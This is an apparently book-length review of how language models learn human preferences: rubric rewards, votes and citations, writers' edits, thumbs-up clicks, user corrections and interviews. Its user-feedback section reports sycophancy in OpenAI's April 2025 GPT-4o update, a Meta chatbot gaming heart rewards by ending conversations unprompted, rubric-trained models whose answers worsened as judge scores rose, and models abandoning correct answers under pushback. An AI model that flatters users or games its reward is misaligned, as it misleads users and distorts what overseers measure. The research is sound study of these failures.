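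The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training and a stronger model, which cost 20 times as much, to track progress. With all the criteria in use, scores from the stronger judge on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

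Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, so its main effect was to slow the decline. On the medical questions, a developer who stopped training at the peak would have done about as well without dropout. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful sign of when to stop that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the model the criteria, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the criteria. In every main run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

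Yin and colleagues, at Tencent, filter out criteria on which the judge's verdicts are unstable. Their training judge answers each yes-or-no question five times for each reply. If its answers vary as much for one reply as they do between replies, the criterion does not reliably distinguish the replies, and the method drops it for that group. The method calculates the reliability of the combined verdicts with the Spearman–Brown formula, as for the smell panel, with repeated verdicts in place of panellists. If a single verdict has a reliability of 0.10, five together reach only 0.36, which is below the filter's threshold of 0.5.

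During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the signals from the criteria were unstable. Filtering them out raised average scores on five sets of test questions by 3.1 points for a smaller model and 3.7 for a larger one, and added less than 3% to training time. It also brought the training signal closer to the judgements of three human experts. The filter cannot add a missing criterion, though, and because it removes only unstable signals, it will not catch a judge that wrongly accepts a passing mention every time.

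Changing the weights has produced conflicting results. POW3R gives more weight to criteria that some answers meet and others fail. Yang and colleagues found that it did worse than the unchanged rubric, while Yin and colleagues found that it helped. The choice of test questions may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used a different collection from the one used in training, while Yin and colleagues held back questions from the training collections, and a trick that a model learns from one set of criteria is more likely to work on similar ones.

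### Can models write the criteria?

Models can also write rubrics without an outside reference answer. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) had a small model write eight answers to each medical question. A frozen copy of the model combined them into one improved answer and listed at least five criteria that described it. GPT-4o then scored the original eight answers against the list. An answer that met four out of five criteria earned a reward of 0.8.

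Training this way improved HealthBench scores by up to 30%. On two of the three models tested, the self-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians'. On all three, they worked better than having GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the combined one. The gains levelled off as the eight answers became more alike, because combining them then added little. Self-written rubrics are unlikely to cover a danger that none of the eight answers mentioned.

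Both this experiment and Gunjal and colleagues' comparison tested models against physicians' criteria, so physicians still defined success, even if the results might suggest that developers no longer need them to write criteria for training. The tests also relied on overall HealthBench scores, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* coverage rose while appropriateness fell by half. Models trained on two different rubrics could get the same overall score but differ in how often they bury the advice to call an ambulance.

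## Taste in fiction, science and humour: learning from votes, prizes and acceptances

A rubric can reward only what a person or a model has put into words. Readers rarely explain why they upvote a story, and prize juries seldom publish their full standards. But their votes and prizes are recorded, and a model can learn from them directly. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used such records to estimate how much of a community's taste a program can check, how much written criteria can capture, and how much a model can learn only from examples.

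### 317 million judgements

The CreativePreferences dataset has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. Some of its judgements are yes-or-no decisions by a gatekeeper, such as whether a conference accepts a paper. Others are an expert's picks from a pool, such as prizewinners. The rest are crowd totals of upvotes, followers or citations.

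Most of the 317 million judgements are either reactions to news outlets' tweets (about 219 million) or votes on jokes (76 million). Only 16 million are recorded individually. For the rest, the dataset has only a total for each text, which hides disagreement. A story with 50 upvotes, for example, may have pleased 50 readers and bored 5,000 others who did not vote.

### Three models of the same preference

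For each task, Spangher and colleagues built up to three models, each with more to go on than the one before.

The simplest model uses only programs, which can run a piece of code or measure how a story's paragraphs are laid out. The next adds criteria in plain English, which a language model scores for each text. For stories, these include whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader interested. The full model is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the texts and people's judgements of them. One of its two versions also receives the criterion scores, and the better version's result counts.

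The measure is AUC, as for the radiology tools. It is the chance that a preferred text scores higher than one that was not preferred, and guessing gives 0.5. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write fiction in response to prompts. A story counts as preferred if its vote score is at least 10. On these stories, programs alone reached 0.609, programs with stated criteria reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792.

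The articulated share compares the last two figures after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%

So the stated criteria captured 57% of what the full model could predict. This figure is not a share of everything readers like, because the full model's predictions are far from perfect.

### Looking for missing criteria

A low share could mean that the search had missed some good criteria. In the main search, a language model compared preferred texts with the others and proposed criteria that might separate them, then looked at the cases these criteria misclassified and proposed more. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC on stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was flattening at about 0.668.

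Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of the criteria still missing with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If nearly every new proposal repeats an old one, there is probably little left to find. Write G for the AUC gained in the last round of searching and μ for the share of that round's proposals that nobody had made before. The missing criteria should then add at most

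G × μ / (1 − μ)

Suppose the last round gained 0.006 and 60% of its proposals were new. The limit is 0.006 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.009.

The estimate assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. It also applies only to the search that produced the numbers, and a different search may find other criteria. In an appendix, the researchers test this by adding criteria from other published search methods. On stories, these raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the gain that the estimate had allowed for. The estimate was too low on nine of the 13 tasks with such a test. Across those tasks, the average share of preference that the criteria missed fell from 38% to 21% after the researchers added the other methods' criteria and the estimated gain from criteria still missing.

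### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model's score can also be too high, because a model trained on raw text will use any clue that predicts the outcome. One task was to predict which very short stories made the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list chosen by a guest editor. The researchers first collected most of the winners from live websites and the other stories from a web archive. The source of the page alone predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. When they took every story from the archive, a simple word-counting model's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.54.

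To find subtler cues, the researchers scrambled the words in each text and checked whether a criterion still predicted the outcome. If it did, it was probably measuring vocabulary or length, whatever its name suggested. They also checked whether a criterion still worked among texts that shared a suspected cue, such as year or topic. Finally, they used a language model to judge whether each feature measured the quality of the work or only its circumstances. They removed some cues from the texts, compared texts that matched on others, and statistically subtracted the rest from the full model's scores.

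For stories, subtracting 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The table shows how this subtraction and the extra criteria change the articulated share.

| Story upvotes | Stated criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| With criteria from other search methods | 0.703 | 0.792 | 70% |
| With 70 cues subtracted from the full model | 0.665 | 0.737 | 70% |
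| With both changes | 0.703 | 0.737 | 86% |

The last figure is probably too high, because subtracting a cue also subtracts any real quality that goes with it (longer stories may be better), and the criteria's own score had no such correction. Even so, a plausible range of 57% to 86% is very wide for a figure that the paper's main text gives as 57%.

Deciding which cues are spurious is a soft judgement. The three strongest cues on the list for stories were choppy paragraphs, blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation, which a fiction editor might well call style. In 13 tasks with this correction, the full model stayed ahead of the stated criteria in only three: story upvotes, citations and one about public comments on proposed regulations, where it led by 0.005. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten as uninformative because the correction is so severe.

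Timing matters even more than these cues. A story's posting time and position in the thread predicted its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Controlling for timing cut the full model's lead over the criteria from 0.097 to 0.037. The lead was larger, between 0.057 and 0.089, in comparisons limited to stories from similar positions in the thread. The full model had therefore learned something about the stories, but a good part of a story's upvote total depends on how early it was posted.

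### Which fields can state their standards

The table gives the main results for some of the tasks, without the corrections above.

| What the model predicted | Programs | With stated criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers accepted by the person who asked | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Press releases that news outlets picked up | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
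| Programming answers accepted by the person who asked | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Papers chosen for a conference spotlight | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Papers accepted by a conference | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Stated criteria typically captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, law and journalism, and less in fiction and peer review. Programmatic checks alone fell well short of the full model even in maths and coding, where developers often assume a program can check everything. In maths, for example, a correct proof is not always the answer the person asking finds most useful.

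Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but stated criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in a typical humour task. Programs captured only about 30%. One of the best criteria for jokes was a familiar one, misdirection followed by a reveal. Another was "virality/shareability", which more or less requires the language model to guess whether people will like the joke. This criterion is explicit, but the knowledge needed to apply it stays inside the model, so the articulated share depends on which model does the scoring. Jokes are also short, and among the tasks based on crowd votes, stated criteria left larger gaps for longer texts.

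Gaps tended to be larger when more people made the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This fits Collins's idea that a society's shared knowledge is the hardest to spell out. But the number of judges explains little of the variation between tasks, and mostly separates crowd votes from other types of judgement. The median gap in AUC was 0.047 for crowd votes and 0.044 for gatekeepers' verdicts, many of which come from one person or a small group. It was 0.022 for experts' picks, which were also the hardest to predict by any method. Popularity could produce the same pattern, because people in a crowd can follow earlier votes, which a single editor doesn't have.

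Some apparent tacit knowledge turned out to be disagreement between groups. One task pooled posts that moderators had removed from four Reddit forums about books and long stories. With one set of weights for all four forums, the stated criteria scored 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. With weights fitted separately to each forum, the same criteria scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators' standards could largely be put into words, but they differed between forums. In eight other tasks, similar splits by genre, subject or government agency did not help.

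Peer review is the only task with a record of several people's individual judgements of each text. For 32,765 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, the researchers randomly split each paper's reviewers into two halves. The halves' average recommendations correlated at only 0.54. One half's average still predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.88, partly because the conference bases its decisions on the reviews. The full model, which was given only text from the paper, reached an AUC of 0.78.

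### Choosing by stated criteria

The gaps affect which texts a system would pick. In 16 tasks, people had chosen between texts that answered the same question or prompt. In 13 of these tasks, the full model's top-ranked text matched their choice more often than the criteria's top-ranked text did. When the two top-ranked texts differed and one of them was the readers' choice, the full model had picked it about 1.5 times as often as the criteria for stories and 4.4 times as often for citations.

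Spangher and colleagues then had three language models write 18 answers to each prompt, under instructions that ranged from casual to literary, and ranked the answers by the stated criteria and by the full model. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top-ranked answer was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For fiction, the criteria gave high scores to escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave high scores to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

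They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. They argue that selecting for stated criteria loses unstated preferences, while the reverse is less true. The experiment supports this only weakly, because no reader judged the answers and nobody trained a model to satisfy either ranking. Some asymmetry was also likely from the start, since the full model can learn whatever the criteria reward, but scores on the criteria don't reflect qualities the criteria omit. The rubric experiments, in which training on criteria made medical answers longer and less accurate, are more direct evidence that training on a list of criteria can reduce qualities the list omits.

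### Is the remainder tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge, such as poorly worded criteria or a weak way of combining them. They call what remains a gap, and explicitly do not claim that it measures tacit knowledge.

Better criteria might still close some of the gap. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and the chick sexer's instruction sheet shows how much one well-aimed interview can add. The criteria also failed to capture some of the useful information in the language model that scored them. When the researchers asked the model directly whether a paper would be highly cited, its answers reached an AUC of 0.835. Combining those answers with the criteria gave 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884 in that test. The language model's training may have included information about which papers became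 famous. On stories, where such information is less likely to help, its direct answers did worse than the criteria.

Another experiment suggests that much of what readers responded to can be described. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes or the criteria. The researchers then trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With about 77,000 examples, it reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the stated criteria. The model trained on descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full-story model's lead over the stated criteria.

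They did this without praising the stories. In a smaller test, plot summaries stripped of evaluative language worked about as well as the original descriptions. So words could convey most of what mattered about a particular story. It was harder to state in general which kinds of story do well, and the model still had to learn that from votes. Polanyi's medical students similarly had to learn from cases.

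Two people also read texts on which the full model did much better than the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define, and whether an idea is new depends on what else people have written. Turning such observations into further criteria never closed more than 0.025 of the gap. This is some evidence that part of the judgement is tacit, though the language model may just have been bad at recognising novelty.

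### Training on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and used found judgement as a reward. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact. Following the philosopher David Hume, they argue that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as the scientific community's verdict.

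From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs. The two papers in a pair come from the same field and year, but one has significantly more citations. Training had two stages:

1. A model called Scientific Judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and predicts which paper has more citations. It earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.
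2. A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares each idea with all the others, and the reward is the share of comparisons an idea wins. An idea that wins five out of seven earns 0.71.

This is the method that taught Hopper to do a backflip, except that the preferences come from citations instead of a person choosing between clips. Another difference is that Scientific Judge only compares ideas with each other, so the reward measures how an idea did against others from the same model.

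The table shows how often different versions of Scientific Judge picked the right paper. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper whichever one is shown first, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Starting model | Main test, before and after training | Papers from 2025, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.3% → 57.9% | 45.5% → 58.7% |
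| Qwen3, 4B | 58.1% → 77.3% | 64.7% → 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7% → 82.7% | 71.7% → 83.1% |

The models did just as well on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, so they had not merely memorised which papers were popular. Tong and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to new fields and to other measures of a paper's reception. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The best trained model scored 82.7%, a difference too small to separate the two on 1,000 pairs. A strong general model apparently already had most of this skill. The test also leaves out pairs of papers with similar citation counts, which would be the hardest to judge.

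Scientific Thinker's ideas won more comparisons than ideas from the same models before training. These wins are again predictions, because a newly proposed idea has no citations.

### Do citations measure taste?

Old papers and papers in large fields collect more citations. Matching papers by field and year corrects for this, but not for fashion within a field. Spangher and colleagues tested the effect of fashion by giving their criteria-based model information about which similar papers had done well. This information alone predicted citations better than all the stated criteria did (0.739 against 0.627), and adding it to the criteria closed 46% of the gap with the full model. The same kind of information helped little or not at all with jokes or stories. Much of what a citation model learns beyond the criteria may therefore be which topics are popular.

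They also found that the features that predict citations agreed only moderately with those that predict which papers a conference will pick as its best, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Mainly theoretical papers were cited less, though a researcher with excellent taste may still prefer theory. Papers whose titles gave a method a name, like "FastGCN:", were cited more, presumably in part because a named method is convenient to use and cite.

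Another problem is that Tong and colleagues define impact as citations over the whole future, but a paper from 2025 has had very little time to collect any. Hume's argument was also about qualified judges, whereas a citation count gives the same weight to someone who built on a result, someone who criticised it and someone who copied the reference from another paper. Citations are useful for predicting attention, but a model rewarded for ideas that should attract them may come to favour whatever is already fashionable, which is roughly the opposite of what people mean when they praise a scientist's taste.

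### One researcher at a time

A citation count adds up thousands of people's decisions, so a model trained on it cannot represent a scientist who disagrees with the field. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate reward model for each person. They took 400 real requests for research ideas and had language models write five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated them, and the team treated each model as a researcher with its own taste.

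The table shows how often some of the reward models ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater did, on requests held out of the training data.

| Whose ratings | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 | Model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% |

The model trained on a rater's own judgements predicted that rater best, though for PhD 1 it beat PhD 2's model by only two points. The difference between people and language models was much larger. A reward model that had learned Haiku's taste almost perfectly did worse than chance at predicting PhD 2's. A language model's ratings may therefore be a poor substitute for a researcher's.

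Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model to propose ideas. To stop persuasive writing from earning a higher reward, another model first rewrote every idea in neutral language. Each PhD researcher compared ideas from their own trained model with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would favour the trained model in at least 19 pairs about one time in ten, and in at least 17 about three times in ten, so these results are encouraging but far from conclusive.

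Most researchers would not agree to rate 2,000 ideas. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms for just 15 comparisons each. A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and these scores are the same for everyone. So few comparisons can be enough because the system then starts from weights that reflect the wider community's preferences and adjusts them to fit each researcher.

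Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than B on novelty and two points lower on generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and generality 0.3 will prefer A, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A second researcher who agrees with these scores but reverses the weights will prefer B, because 0.3 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.6.

Fan and colleagues found that researchers sometimes had opposite preferences that no fixed weighting could reproduce, so the system learns conditional rules as well as weights. A rule might give novelty less weight when a proposal offers little support for it. The system keeps a rule only if it improves predictions of the researcher's other choices, a sensible precaution with only 15 data points.

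The method captures sharply different tastes as weights and rules that a person can read, so individual taste in this field seems at least partly possible to put into words. This does not show that individual differences explain the gaps in the larger study. People on maths and programming forums sometimes offer a bounty, a reward in reputation points for the best answer to a question. When Spangher and colleagues gave their criteria-based model the identity of the person offering each bounty, the gap closed by only 5% for maths and 2% for programming.

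### Learning from writers' edits

Writers can also show their taste by changing a text. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on passages that language models had written and professional writers had edited. An edit works as a comparison, because the writer presumably thinks the new version is better. It is also more precise than an upvote, because the two versions differ only where the writer changed the text. That leaves fewer irrelevant differences that a model could learn to treat as quality, and neither version had the advantage of being posted earlier.

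The reward models were tested on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. Leading language models of the time did barely better than guessing, while the best reward model was right 74% of the time. When it picked one of several revisions of a draft, nine experienced writers preferred its pick 66% of the time.

The writers produced these edits on request, so the data is elicited and much more expensive per example than votes. It also covers a narrower skill. An editor who replaces a cliché shows what was wrong with that sentence, but may have no way to show through edits that the story was not worth telling. Forum readers can show this by not voting for it.

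## Ordinary users: one-click ratings in ChatGPT and interviews by a model

Chatbot users constantly judge the replies they get, and developers can train on the judgements that are recorded, such as clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after training it partly on these clicks. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update completely on 28 April.

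### How the clicks tipped the balance

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

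Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the clicks it is likely to get, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the clicks get 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training then favours the flattering reply, even though the honest one scores higher on the primary reward.

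OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for the same update without the clicks, so it is uncertain how much the clicks contributed. Sycophancy also has other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected. Every version with further training did this more often, apparently including those that had learned from sample replies but not yet from anyone's preferences.

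Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, and people seemed to like the new version. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get favourable ones, so the test was a poor way to find out whether the clicks were misleading.

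Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody flagged sycophancy, but some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics and launched the model. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to let testers' judgements block future launches, even when A/B tests look good.

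The testers' unease was a soft judgement, like a doctor's gut feeling about a sick child, and this time it was right. But OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from one correct warning how much weight to give such unease.

### What a click leaves out

OpenAI said in its first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates a reply right after reading it knows whether it was pleasant, but may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good. Users don't rate most replies, and the ratings they do give don't include a reason, so a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same as one for a compliment.

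*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users had presumably never thought of leaving one. Smell catalogues have the same problem, because an entry may lack the word "nutty" only because nobody thought to add it.

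The team then trained three versions of a Llama model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, but varied the weight on predicted hearts. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

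The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in the second week, though people who already like a chatbot would probably do both.

Still, a 28% rise only takes the chatbot from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The training that produced this rise made its replies in general more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

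The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations when users hadn't asked it to. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wrote a new farewell each time. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without hearts.

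The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues state in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". This overstates the result, because the version with the 28% rise was 16% less helpful and also less safe. The version with a weight of 0.1 was a more reasonable compromise.

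### Learning from the next message

Users' next messages contain much more feedback than their clicks do. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user retried a request and added a correction or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

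To train on the corrections, Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite the reply the user complained about. They then treated the rewrite as the winner of a comparison with the original. A model judge compared the trained model's replies to new messages with ChatGPT's original replies and chose the trained model's 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. A control version, trained on replies rewritten without the complaint, reached 46.3%, so the users' feedback accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points.

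The method also depended on a filter that removed poor requests and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. In a separate comparison, training gained 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. Much of the judgement about which replies were better therefore came from reward models, which typically learn from comparisons by paid raters. Another weakness was that the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's to avoid training on OpenAI's output, so some users' complaints may not have fitted the replies they were paired with. Even so, ten people who compared replies preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

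Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got more mixed results. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new replies, then trained two small models to copy those replies. The table shows the scores of one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat.

| Training | Short questions | Long, complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
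| Encourage replies that users praised, discourage those they criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to randomly chosen messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies where users had criticised the old one | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Replies written using the criticism scored best on short questions, a gain that appeared in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. On long questions, they scored worse than the other two kinds of new reply in all four combinations.

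One explanation that Liu and colleagues suggest seems plausible. A user who asks for a plot and then for an axis label wanted something that the first message didn't mention. Training on the corrected reply teaches the model to add things before users ask for them. That can help with a short, vague question, but someone who has written long, precise instructions probably wants the model to follow them.

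Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for going along with improper requests. Feedback is also hard to identify. When the researchers labelled conversations by hand, their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewritten replies or a reward model. They rely on the fact that a model can often improve a reply once its prompt includes the user's complaint. In one of their examples, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. The method takes each word of the original reply and calculates how the complaint changes its probability:

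signal = ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 60% to 6%. The signal is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in replies like this one. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50% to 60%, the signal is ln(1.2), or about 0.18, and training makes that word slightly more likely. When the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

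Training on 14,000 conversations that contained feedback modestly raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations slightly raised three of the scores and slightly lowered the other two.

The method assumes that the model's reply improves after a complaint, which is doubtful when the user is wrong. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named a different answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Learning from such reactions could teach a model to give in even sooner. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell well-meant feedback from hostile feedback, and their five tests do not measure sycophancy.

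People who use writing and coding assistants also correct the drafts themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers training a model on the edited text either as an example to copy or as the preferred version in a comparison with the model's draft. But the users in the experiments were simulated, and real users in a hurry may leave faults uncorrected.

These studies also suggest that different kinds of feedback favour different styles. When Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, 84.5% seemed to want serious, formal replies and 4.9% casual, friendly ones. Hearts, however, had pushed Meta's chatbot towards a bubbly tone. The two groups used different products for different purposes, so neither style can be taken as what users in general prefer.

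### Letting the model ask

Clicks, complaints and edits all depend on users volunteering a judgement. A model can also ask for one, as knowledge engineers did when they interviewed experts. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 people and three tasks in which preferences vary:

- recommending online articles;
- deciding when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread;
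- deciding which email addresses a program should accept as valid.

Each person spent five minutes answering one of three types of question from GPT-4: whether they liked examples it had made up, yes-or-no questions about general preferences, or open questions such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph describing what they wanted. In the article task, some people labelled existing articles instead.

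Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from the conversation, paragraph or labels. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" an 80% chance, it scored 0.8 when the person answered "yes" and 0.2 when they answered "no".

Questioning people beat using their own written instructions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded fast improvement. Yes-or-no questions beat written instructions on all three tasks, although the groups in the loaf-of-bread task were too small to rule out chance. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

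People can draw distinctions in particular cases that they would not think to write down. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation. The participant accepted stealing to feed a family but objected to stealing to get back at the corporation. People also misdescribe their own preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, predictions based on written instructions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though this could be chance.

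Each person's answers were added to GPT-4's prompt, so they affected only predictions about that person and did not change the model. The clicks in OpenAI's update, however, changed a model for everyone who used it.

### Two hours of interview

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues collected far more information about each person. An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script by sociologists, which covered topics from the person's life story to their views on race and policing, and generated follow-up questions as it went. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the entire transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the answers served as context and did not update the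 model.

The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did it all again. No test can show someone's true attitude to a public policy, so the researchers used each person's consistency between the two sessions as the benchmark.

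On the survey, participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised accuracy:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The next table puts this figure in context. The two approximate percentages are worked back from the normalised figures.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
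|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.03% | 0.33 |
| A short description the person wrote | about 57% | 0.70 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | about 58% | 0.71 |
| The two-hour interview | 68.85% | 0.85 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 81.25% | 1.00 |

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that the 85% is a normalised score, not the raw rate of agreement. On this scale, guessing already scores 0.33 and using four facts about a person scores 0.71, so the interview adds about 0.14, or 11 percentage points before normalising.

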